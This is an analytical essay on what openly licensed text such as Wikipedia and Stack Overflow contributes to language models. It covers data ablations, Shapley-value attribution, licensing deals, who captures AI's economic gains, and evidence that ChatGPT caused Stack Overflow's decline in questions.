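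Wikipedia seems to matter most where little other text exists. In *PashtoCorp*, Rahman (2026) collected 1.25 billion words of Pashto from 39 sources and trained models with one group of sources left out at a time. Wikipedia made up only 0.7% of the documents, but without it the model's score for recognising names of people, places and organisations was 10.3%, against 19.6% with the full collection. The size of this drop is unreliable because Rahman trained the full model for 750 steps and the others for only 400, ran each comparison once, and used a test that overlaps with Wikipedia. Among the 400-step models, which can be compared more fairly, the one without Wikipedia still did worst, but the one without PDF books and reports did almost as badly, at 12.9%.

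*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) describes two experiments with T5, a Google model trained on English web pages. Further training on Wikipedia had virtually no effect on how well T5 answered factual questions, even though Wikipedia contained the answers. A new T5 trained on Wikipedia alone did much worse. The web pages had apparently taught T5 much of what it could learn from Wikipedia, as well as other things that it could not.

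Retraining is expensive, so some researchers instead try to measure a source's contribution by making a finished model forget, or "unlearn", the source. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024), a model that had unlearned C programs scored 5.9 on a test of factual questions, while one that had unlearned a large collection of web pages scored 18.3. C programs are unlikely to contain more trivia than the web does. Unlearning probably damages other abilities along with the target, which makes it a poor measure.

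Developers also show how much they value a source by how often they repeat it in training. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They trained a small model on each of the larger sources, found that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality, and set each source's share of the training mix by hand.

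| Source | Share of the filtered text | Share of the training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow | 4.9% | 13.5% |
| Wikipedia and other Wikimedia sites | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| US patents | 36.0% | 4.1% |

The final stage of training used only the text the developers considered best, and Stack Exchange and the Wikimedia sites together made up 30% of it. Per word, the developers therefore rated these two sources far above patents. But the proportions don't show how much worse the model would have been without either source.

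### Models trained only on open text

Kandpal and colleagues used the mixture to train two Comma models, with 7 billion weights each, and compared them with models of similar size trained on unlicensed text. The table shows the average over eleven tests and separate scores for three of them. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, in HellaSwag the model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation, and in HumanEval it writes short programs.

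| Model | Training tokens | Average | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma (open text only) | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 |
| Comma (open text only) | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
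| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Open text was therefore enough to match models with similar training budgets that companies had released in 2023 and 2024. Comma did particularly well on exam subjects and programming, which research papers, public code and Stack Exchange cover in depth. It did badly on HellaSwag, probably because little of the everyday writing on personal blogs and hobby sites has an open licence. Open text was also in short supply, so Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens.

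The match is less close when only the data differs. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion weights on 300 billion tokens from each of nine collections. Training on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages, gave an average score of 0.57, compared with 0.50 for the Comma mixture and 0.47 for the English part of Common Corpus, another open collection.

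One newer collection, MixtureVitae, almost closes the gap, at 0.56. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, describe it as "permissive-first". Its 211 billion tokens include government websites without an explicit licence and a large amount of text written by other AI models. Those models had permissive licences, but their training data may not have, which is why Kandpal and colleagues excluded such text. MixtureVitae's advantage over Comma is also uneven. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that it catches up with FineWeb-Edu almost entirely because of two tests where practice with questions and reasoning helps. On the other nine, it scores 0.59 to FineWeb-Edu's 0.64.

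These experiments measure how good a model can be when trained on open text alone, not how much worse a model trained on both open and other text would be without the open text. The two can be very different when the other text covers much of the same material.

### When two sources overlap

Suppose an encyclopaedia and a collection of textbooks contain nearly the same facts. A model trained on both earns its developer 100, a model trained on only one earns 90, and a model trained on neither earns nothing. If the developer drops either source from the full set, it loses 10, but if it drops both, it loses 100.

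Two sources jointly support a value of 100, so their average value is 50. Each has a marginal value of 10, which is what it adds when the other is already there. A developer deciding whether to pay for one more source should look at the marginal value. But it is the wrong figure for judging how much the developer owes to all its sources together, because the two marginal values add up to only 20 of the 100.

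The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the whole amount. Contributors arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase at the moment of arrival. The Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(contributors before i, plus i) − v(contributors before i)]

Here v is what a group can earn without the others, and φᵢ is contributor i's share. With only the two sources, whichever is added first gets 90 and the other gets 10, so each averages 50. But text earns nothing until somebody trains a model on it, so the developer, with its computers and engineers, has to be a third contributor.

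| Order of arrival | Encyclopaedia | Textbooks | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia, textbooks, developer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Encyclopaedia, developer, textbooks | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Textbooks, encyclopaedia, developer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Textbooks, developer, encyclopaedia | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Developer, encyclopaedia, textbooks | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Developer, textbooks, encyclopaedia | 10 | 90 | 0 |
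| Average | 18.3 | 18.3 | 63.3 |

The developer receives more than the two sources combined because it has no substitute in this example, while each source can nearly replace the other. If the two sources count as one contributor, the developer and the combined source each get 50, since neither can earn anything without the other. The sources' combined share rises from 36.7 to 50, although the model and its data are unchanged. So even this apparently neutral calculation depends on who is counted as a separate contributor.

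For an individual author, the removal measure usually gives a figure close to zero. If 20 websites state a fact that adds 1 to the model's value, removing any one of them changes nothing, but removing all 20 lowers the value by 1. A company can therefore truthfully tell any one of these authors that it doesn't need them, but not all 20 together. The Shapley value gives each site 0.05, leaving aside the developer's part. An author's share can still be tiny. If the encyclopaedia's 18.3 were in millions of dollars and ten million people had written equal parts of it, each would get $1.83.

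Authors have a much stronger individual claim when their knowledge appears nowhere else, as with the only good medical text on a rare disease or a small encyclopaedia in an under-documented language. Payments based on the Shapley value would also reward copying unless somebody first established who wrote what. If a twenty-first site copied the fact from one of the others, it would receive a share too, and the original author's share would fall.

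Nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for a real model, because that would require a separate training run for every combination of sources. The 30 sources of the Common Pile have more than a billion combinations. Kandpal and Raffel discuss faster approximations but think that the ones that need the least computation are too inaccurate to use for setting payments. Somebody would also have to choose what v measures. A two-point gain on an exam benchmark might be worth nothing to customers, or it might be the reason everyone buys one model instead of its rival.

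A large share in such a calculation doesn't establish a right to payment either. Kandpal and Raffel consider an objection similar to the tutor comparison, that a software engineer who gets a raise after learning from a blog post owes its author nothing. They still think AI companies should pay, because the companies use so much labour and their products are so lucrative. That is a judgement about fairness, which removal experiments can't test.

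### What developers add

The opposing view is that free text now contributes less to a model's quality than what developers supply through computing power, engineering, purchased expert data and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming exercises, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Much of what the model learns this way comes from its own attempts, so nobody needs to have published the solutions.

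Some of the evidence for this view is strong. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B is only slightly larger than Comma but scored 94.5 on programming, against 36.5 for the version of Comma trained on one trillion tokens. Alibaba had a far larger training budget, but it also trained Qwen3 on 36 times as many tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effect of computing from the effect of text. Kandpal and colleagues include Qwen3 only as a point of reference.

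Better selection makes a clearer difference. *The Pile* (2021) showed that a collection of hand-picked sources, including Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and public code, produced much better models than filtered web pages did. Filtering has since improved so much that Nezhurina and colleagues now find that well-filtered web text produces better models than the Pile. Their best model, trained on a web collection called Nemotron-CC-HQ, also matched SmolLM2, another group's model of the same size, with about one eleventh of the computing, although the two models differed in more than their data.

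How developers rework a text can matter as much as which text they choose. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how a team at the French company Pleias and several universities used AI models to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A model with 600 million weights trained on this material beat an identical model trained on unmodified English Wikipedia by at least 16 points on multiple-choice tests. Removing the written-out reasoning lowered the score on open-ended questions from 24.3% to 22.0% but barely affected factual recall. So the reworking added a good deal that the original articles did not supply. But the AI models that did the reworking had learned from earlier training data, so some of the value that seems to come from engineering comes from older text.

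The evidence on how much purchased data and reinforcement learning contribute at the leading companies is mostly indirect. *It's All Training* reports that many of these companies now build their own synthetic datasets and publish none of them. Williams thinks that the commons supplies most of the value, but also notes that companies are spending more and more on proprietary data. This rising spending shows where developers expect the next improvement to come from, but not how much of the existing model they could have built without free text, for the same reason that a high replacement cost doesn't show how much the text contributes.

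The two sides often argue about different questions because text and computing multiply each other's effect. Reinforcement learning works only if some of the model's attempts succeed, and a model that had never learned language or programming from text would almost never succeed. The opposing view is probably right about additions to an existing model, since another month of training may add a lot while another copy of Wikipedia adds nothing. It is a much weaker account of the whole model's value, because without any text there would be nothing for further training to improve.

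### What secrecy leaves unknown

Outsiders can't determine how much of a model's value comes from open knowledge, because the companies with the most valuable models don't disclose their training data. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last generation of models with transparent data, including LLaMA, used Stack Exchange as a core source. OpenAI made a formal agreement with Stack Overflow in 2024, so the material evidently still had some value to the company. But outsiders don't know how often current developers repeat such sources in training, how much of their data they buy or generate, or how much of a model's ability comes from training after the first stage.

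Experiments on small open models are an imperfect substitute for experiments on the leading commercial ones. Magnusson and colleagues ranked collections of training data by training models of 150 million weights on them. The rankings correctly predicted the better of two collections for models of 1 billion weights about 80% of the time. But rankings can change with model size. In Nezhurina and colleagues' tests, MixtureVitae came eighth of nine collections for models of 130 million weights and fourth for models of 1.7 billion. The leading commercial models are far larger still, and only their developers have the data and computers to repeat the removal experiments on them.

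## Who receives the gains?

Nobody has to pay for text that is free to copy, so its authors get no money from a model trained on it, however much it contributes. Most of the gains go to the users of the models, the companies that develop them, the suppliers of chips and cloud computing, and sometimes the owners of the websites where the authors wrote. How much each group receives depends largely on how easily buyers can find a substitute for what it supplies.

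Suppose a month of AI use is worth 100 to a customer, and the chips and electricity for it cost 30. That leaves a gain of 70 to divide.

| Market | Price | Customer gains | Developer gains | Chip supplier gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no rivals | 100 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| One leading model and a weaker open-weight rival | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Several equally good models | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
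| Several equally good models, scarce chips | 60 | 40 | 0 | 30 |

The open-weight rival is worth 80 to the customer, and any host can offer it for 30. Since the customer can always gain 50 by using it, the leading developer can't charge more than 50. When chips are scarce, developers bid up chip prices, and the chip supplier receives part of the gains that would otherwise have gone to customers through competition.

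Suppose the leading model's advantage of 20 comes from a single archive. If the archive's owner can keep rivals out, the developer would pay up to 20 for access. If anyone may copy the archive, the rival can train on it too, so the advantage disappears and the price falls to 30. Strong competition therefore passes the value of free text on to users, and neither the developer nor the authors can charge for it.

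The example leaves out the cost of training. A developer has to recover that cost by charging more than it costs to run the model, so if competition pushes the price down to the running cost, investors lose money.

### What users gain

Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for AI by asking American adults whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500, chosen at random for each person. The share of people who refused each offer gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average sum that users would need to give up AI for the month.

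In March 2026, with 1,908 usable responses, the average was $124.50 a month. Multiplying it by the estimated number of American users aged 18 to 64 gives the annual total:

$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025. *What is generative AI worth?*, an update by Nguyen, one of the economists, puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the latest growth came from new users.

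The gains are very unequal. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. The calculation counts those who refused as if they would have accepted $500, so they alone contribute about $60 to the average of $124.50.

The total could be too low, because some of these people might have wanted far more than $500. It could also be too high, because nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people usually demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it.

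The decline of public forums also complicates the estimate, because the survey measures what people would lose by giving up AI, given the alternatives they have today. Suppose a programmer gets answers worth $30 a month from AI and could get answers worth $20 from a free forum. Without AI, the programmer would lose only $10 a month in value. If the forum closes, that loss rises to $30. The measured surplus triples, but the programmer is no better off. This could explain some of the growth since 2025, though the survey can't show how much.

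Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers receive most of the gains, because the estimated surplus of $172 billion far exceeds their figure of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue. But the revenue figure is a forecast for 2025 that leaves out business customers. An earlier calculation by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), compared a surplus of $97 billion in 2024 with American revenue of about $7 billion. Revenue has since grown enormously, so a ratio of 12 or 14 to 1 no longer reliably describes how users and developers divide the gains.

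### Developers, chips and clouds

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. In the same quarter, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to the stock-market filing described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The revenues aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes the sales that cloud partners make for it, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

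OpenAI and Anthropic have both been cutting prices. Dina lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's renewed growth. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and suggests competitors' price cuts may be the reason. The consumer survey also points to strong competition. Respondents used 2.6 AI products on average, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI. This suggests that most people could switch without losing much.

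Chips are much harder to replace. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its net income was $65.3 billion, more than double the combined quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so its products cost only about a quarter of their sale price to make and deliver. However, Nvidia also sells to many other companies, and its customers will use the chips for years. Its profit therefore isn't simply a share of what people paid for AI that quarter. Some of it comes from investors betting on future demand.

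Anthropic's accounts show how expensive scarce computing can be for a developer. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. The short-notice computing cost significantly more than comparable capacity under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. The company has now committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, including $121 billion for Google's cloud. Google also sells its own models, so it can profit even when a customer prefers Anthropic's.

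Nvidia has been able to raise its prices while developers cut theirs. In August 2026, server makers said its flagship AI chips would cost 17% more, according to The Information's briefing *Nvidia to Raise Flagship AI Chip Prices 17%* (2026). Of the four markets in the table, the one with several good models and scarce chips seems most like today's.

Investors cover the difference when a developer's costs exceed its revenue. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, on its adjusted figures, so its investors are in effect paying for part of what its users receive. Some of that money goes into developing future models, so only part of the loss subsidizes today's users.

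### Stack Overflow after the questions stopped

Website owners can profit from an archive even as people stop adding to it. *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI* (Oh, Sherwood News) reported that Stack Overflow's annual revenue had "roughly doubled to $115 million" since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The evidence supports the $115 million figure but not the doubling. *How AI decimated this Prosus company* (The Citizen) follows Stack Overflow's results through the accounts of its owner, Prosus, a Dutch technology investor that bought the site in 2021.

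| Period | Revenue | Trading loss |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to March 2022 | $54 million | $34 million |
| Year to March 2023 | $94 million | $84 million |
| Year to March 2024 | $98 million | $57 million |
| Year to March 2025 | $115 million | $22 million |

Stack Overflow took in $94 million in the year that included ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and its annual revenue has grown by 22% since then. Revenue doubled only if the starting point is the $54 million figure, which covers about eight months.

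Meanwhile, the number of questions posted on the public forum fell from about 300,000 a month at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic to just under 7,000 in December 2025, according to The Citizen. Excluding questions that were later deleted, the December figure was below 3,500.

The company had found another source of income before the worst of this decline. It sells businesses a private version of the forum for their staff, once called Stack Overflow for Teams and now called Stack Internal (Stack Overflow, 2025). In March 2023 this product was bringing in $55 million a year, equal to more than half of the company's revenue that year. It now includes AI tools that draw on the public archive, and Oh reports that 25,000 companies use it.

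AI developers also pay Stack Overflow a blanket fee to train on its public data. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, would not name the customers or say how much they pay, according to *Stack Overflow is remaking itself into an AI data provider*, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $115 million comes from licensing. Between the years ending in March 2023 and March 2025, the company's trading loss shrank by $62 million but its revenue rose by only $21 million, so about two thirds of the improvement came from cutting costs, including through mass layoffs.

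Prosus itself has written off $1.178 billion, or 68% of the price it paid for Stack Overflow. AI is only part of the explanation, since Prosus had booked $806 million of this by March 2023 and attributed those losses to interest rates and the economy. A year later, Prosus (2024) named both generative AI and economic conditions as reasons for Stack Overflow's disappointing revenue growth.

The programmers who wrote the answers received none of the money. They had published their work under a share-alike licence, which requires credit but not payment. They can benefit from cheap AI, but on no better terms than anyone else, however many questions they answered.

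### Selling what is already free

A developer can download Wikipedia or old Stack Overflow answers without buying them, so a paid deal has to provide more than the text. Stack Overflow, for example, exports metadata about its answers. In Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?*, the engineer Mandi Walls mentions the kind of information that programmers used to rely on, such as when someone posted a solution and whether that person had answered many earlier questions. Buyers may also want a fast, reliable feed of new material, or a contract that spares them a legal dispute over training.

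Wikimedia Enterprise, which the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2021, sells structured copies of Wikipedia and its sister projects, along with rapid updates and guaranteed technical support. In January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers, in addition to Google, but did not disclose what each pays. The income helps pay for the Foundation's work, including its servers, but volunteer editors receive no share. Vincent and Pham describe the service as a structured way for technology companies to support peer production. That support still depends on companies wanting the service, because the Foundation cannot withhold the text itself.

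Reddit, a network of discussion forums, has more bargaining power. Its users' posts carry no open licence, so it can refuse access and threaten to sue companies that copy them anyway. Reddit's stock-market prospectus of February 2024 reported licensing contracts worth $203 million in total over two to three years, of which the company expected at least $66.4 million in 2024. Oh instead writes that Reddit made more than $200 million from licensing in 2024. Reddit keeps the money, and its users have no contractual claim to it.

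News publishers can withhold even more, because they usually own the copyright in their articles and can put new ones behind a paywall. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 it reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The publishers receive this money, and journalists get a share only if their employer or an agreement provides for one. Authors outside such deals may have to sue, as book authors did before settling with Anthropic.

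These payments are small compared with what developers spend on computing. The $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-notice computing in three months was more than 40 times Stack Overflow's annual revenue. The difference reflects bargaining power, since Nvidia can refuse to deliver chips to a company that doesn't pay, whereas contributors to an openly licensed archive can't withhold their text.

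### Do private firms capture the value?

Williams's charge that AI companies turn common wealth into private gain fits their revenue better than their profits. OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in the third quarter, while American consumers received benefits worth well over $100 billion a year, according to the survey. Even if the true figure were half that, it would be hard to argue that developers keep most of the value. Nvidia is the company with the clearest large gain, which comes from scarce hardware.

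Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators captured about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. This finding supports the argument that most of the value reaches users. But the figure is an average across many technologies and markets, and a provider with few rivals could keep much more than 3%.

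Current losses don't rule out private capture either. Investors accept them because they expect profits later, and a company can lose money for years while it builds a position that eventually lets it raise prices. The losses also don't show that contributors are treated fairly. On present evidence, low prices pass a large part of the value to users, but contributors share in the gains only as users, so what they receive doesn't depend on what they contributed. An editor who spent thousands of hours on Wikipedia but rarely uses a chatbot gets much less from AI than a heavy user who has never edited a page.

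### If prices rise

Vincent and Pham warn that providers could withdraw their subsidies. The survey allows a rough estimate of how much users would lose. If every AI tool became $12 a month more expensive, about half of American users would apparently give them up, since they value access at less than that. The other half, about 58 million people, would pay developers an extra $8 billion a year. Most of the surplus would remain, because it goes to people who value AI at far more than $12 a month.

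To capture that larger part, a provider has to charge heavy users more than light ones, which it can do by charging for the amount of text a model processes. Anthropic earns most of its revenue this way and less from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Advertising brings in revenue from users who pay nothing. OpenAI introduced it in ChatGPT in February 2026 and by August was on course to earn $1 billion a year from it, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. This is about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion.

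A single provider that raised its prices would lose customers to the others. The $12 example assumes that all providers raise prices at once, which could happen if computing costs rose or investors stopped covering losses. Open-weight models would limit how much developers could increase their margins, but these models also need chips, so they offer less protection against higher computing costs.

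### If models replace their users' work

The gains would also go to different people if companies bought AI to replace employees rather than assist them. If an employee earns 60,000 a year, a model that makes them 10% more productive is worth about 6,000 a year to the employer. If the model replaces the employee, the employee loses the salary and the model is worth up to 60,000 a year. A provider without rivals could charge almost that much. If several providers offered equally good models and the computing cost 10,000, the price would fall towards 10,000 and the employer would save about 50,000 a year. Competition could later lead employers to pass much of that saving on to their customers through lower prices.

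Landymore cites OpenAI's president as saying that businesses already provide most of the company's revenue. These businesses' gains from AI go first to their owners, and reach employees or customers only through higher wages or lower prices. The consumer survey doesn't measure this part of the market, but almost half of its respondents used AI for work. About a fifth thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would automate their jobs.

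The survey might not detect the harm if those fears came true. It asks how much one person would have to be paid to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. A programmer whose pay had fallen because of AI might ask for more than before, since working without it would make the next job harder to get. The measured surplus could then rise while programmers, including those whose public answers helped train the models, became poorer.

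## Did AI cause the fall in public programming questions?

Stack Overflow had been losing questions for years when ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so AI can't account for the whole decline. There is good evidence that AI made the decline much steeper, but the most careful measurements cover only the first six months after the release. The later collapse is harder to attribute, although no explanation other than AI fits its size.

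### The count from 2014 to 2026

Anyone can query Stack Overflow's database through the Stack Exchange Data Explorer. The marketing news site PPC Land published results from an August 2026 query, which show that monthly questions fell from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026. That is fewer than the 3,744 the site received in August 2008, when it was still in closed testing, according to *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, an essay by a former contributor.

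| Period | Questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | 181,994 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | 156,338 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 154,605 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,356 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 65,709 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,221 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,082 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | 1,760 |

The monthly average number of questions fell by about 71,000 between 2016 and 2022 and by almost 110,000 after that, so roughly two fifths of the loss came before ChatGPT. But the annual total, which had shrunk by about 8% a year from 2016 to 2022, fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. The Stack Overflow user Steve Bennett calculated that the year-on-year decline then grew every month from September 2025, from 75.6% to 85.9%. By July 2026 it had eased to 78.2%, and July's total was 34% above June's, but one month isn't enough to show that the number of questions has stopped falling.

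Some published counts are wrong because they treat an unfinished month as a full one. In January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* put the monthly total at about 300 questions. The total for the whole month was 2,910, or 94 a day, so 300 was about three days' worth.

Other counts differ because the usual query leaves out deleted questions, so the total for any month shrinks as moderators and users delete posts. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gave 3,862 questions for December 2025, but only 3,314 of them remained by August 2026. The former contributor's essay uses Stack Exchange's official programming interface and gives 1,346 questions for July 2026 instead of 1,442. The same interface gives 207,189 for March 2014, while Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 209,224 from an older copy of the data. These differences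 hardly affect the size of the decline.

Including deleted questions changes when the decline appears to begin. The chart in Oh's article includes them and peaks at about 300,000 questions a month during the Covid-19 pandemic, whereas the count of surviving questions peaks in 2014. Only 182,854 questions from April 2020 still exist, so roughly four in ten have been deleted. Part of the apparent decline between 2014 and 2020 therefore seems to reflect deletions rather than less interest in asking questions. With or without deleted questions, the count fell by about 98% between the spring of 2020 and December 2025. This doesn't support PPC Land's suggestion that deletions hide some of the total fall because older questions have had more time to disappear.

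### Comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites

To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers must estimate how many posts Stack Overflow would have had without it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues based their estimate on four question-and-answer sites that ChatGPT should have affected less.

| Comparison site | Subject | Reason to expect a smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics Stack Exchange | University mathematics | The free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics |
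| MathOverflow | Research mathematics | The free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics |
| Stack Overflow in Russian | Programming | OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia |
| Segmentfault | Programming, in Chinese | OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China |

Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Suppose one site's posts fall from 60,000 a week to 45,000, while a comparison site's fall from 1,000 to 900. The comparison site lost 10%, so without ChatGPT the first site would presumably have lost 10% too and had 54,000 posts. It has 45,000, which is 17% fewer, and the method attributes that 17% to ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did this for all five sites at once with a regression:

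log(Postsₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β × Treatedₚₜ + εₚₜ

Postsₚₜ is the number of questions and answers on site p in week t. The term αₚ accounts for the sites' different sizes, and λₜ accounts for anything that affected all the sites in the same week, such as a holiday. Treatedₚₜ is 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release onwards and 0 otherwise, and εₚₜ is the remaining variation. β therefore measures the change on Stack Overflow beyond the change on the other sites. Because the equation uses logarithms, the proportional change is e^β − 1.

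The data covered 48 weeks before the release and 25 weeks from then on. The estimate of β was −0.163, which means Stack Overflow had about 15% fewer posts, on average over the six months, than expected from the comparison sites. The gap opened about eight weeks after the release, widened as more people adopted ChatGPT, and settled at around 25% by the end of April 2023. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in half a year. At the earlier rate of decline, a drop of that size would have taken two to three years.

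The standard error of the average implies a wide 95% range, from roughly 5% to 24%. For questions alone, the estimated fall was 10%, and the 95% range just includes zero. The evidence of a fall is therefore stronger for questions and answers combined than for questions alone, which the long series counts.

The estimate also assumes that activity on Stack Overflow would otherwise have moved in parallel with activity on the other sites. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that it had moved similarly before the release. Their result also held when they allowed each site its own trend, started the data in 2019, or dropped the Russian and Chinese sites.

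They regard the 25% as a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites as well. Some Russian and Chinese programmers, for example, used it through virtual private networks. If ChatGPT cut posts on the comparison sites by 5%, posting on Stack Overflow would be 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71%, of what it would have been without ChatGPT, a loss of 29%. Any AI-written answers that people pasted into Stack Overflow would also have made the loss look smaller.

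But 25% is a lower bound only if nothing else reduced activity on Stack Overflow more than on the other sites in those months. Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written posts, which began within a week of ChatGPT's release, may have done so by discouraging some people from answering.

### Which posts disappeared?

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no sign that ChatGPT had replaced only beginners' questions and duplicates, whose loss would have done the archive little harm. They scored each post by its upvotes minus its downvotes five weeks after it appeared, and the proportions of good and bad posts hardly changed. Votes are an imperfect measure of quality, but experienced users also posted less.

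| Author's earlier posts | Estimated change in posts |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1 to 10 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

The more experienced users cut back mainly on answers, possibly because an answer brings its author less attention with fewer people on the site. If so, ChatGPT can discourage people from answering even if they never use it.

The decline also varied by programming language. Questions about Python and JavaScript fell more than average, and across 69 languages and tools the fall tended to be larger for those with more projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code (a correlation of −0.45). ChatGPT had learned from this code, so it was probably better at the popular languages. Questions about CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, rose slightly, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. Programmers' pay made no clear difference.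 This part of the analysis didn't use the comparison sites, because their topic labels differ from Stack Overflow's.

### Why did Reddit hold up?

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) compared questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics in the months around ChatGPT's release with those in the same months a year earlier. Questions fell by about 20% within 15 weeks, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' summary. This method could mislead if the site's decline was already speeding up that winter. The comparison with other sites has a different weakness, since those sites could be badly chosen. Because the two methods share few weaknesses, their agreement makes a real effect more likely.

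Burtch and colleagues also predicted Stack Overflow's traffic after the release, using a combination of other popular websites whose traffic had closely tracked it beforehand. Actual visits were about a million a day, or 12%, below the prediction. In August 2023, Stack Overflow acknowledged a similar drop of 14%, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow’s fall greatly exaggerated?*, which contrasts that figure with a blog post's claim of 50%.

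On Reddit, communities devoted to the same programming topics showed no detectable decline. Burtch and colleagues attribute this to "social fabric". Stack Overflow is designed for exchanging information, whereas programmers on Reddit have stronger social ties, and a chatbot can replace an answer more easily than other people's company. This is plausible, but they compared two sites that differ in many ways and did not test social ties directly. Reddit may also have gained some of the people who left Stack Overflow, which would have hidden any losses to ChatGPT. The data end in March 2023, so they don't show how today's models have affected Reddit.

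Still, the contrast weakens one alternative explanation. If programmers had simply had fewer problems to discuss that winter, both sites should have become quieter.

The two research teams disagree about newcomers. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose, which suggests that newer users were leaving. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that first-time posters declined least. The teams measured experience differently, one by account age and the other by number of earlier posts, and they used different comparisons. These differences might explain the discrepancy, but nobody has yet resolved it.

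### Harder questions, but fewer of them

In September 2026, Han and colleagues reported that the share of advanced questions on Stack Overflow had risen from 15% to 53.8% in the three years after ChatGPT's release, while the share of basic questions had fallen from about a third to 7%. The number of advanced questions still fell over this period, so their larger share does not show that people bring their hard problems to the public forum as often as before.

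| | Average month in 2022 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 111,356 | 3,314 |
| Advanced share | 15% | 53.8% |
| Advanced questions | about 16,700 | about 1,800 |
| Other questions | about 94,700 | about 1,500 |

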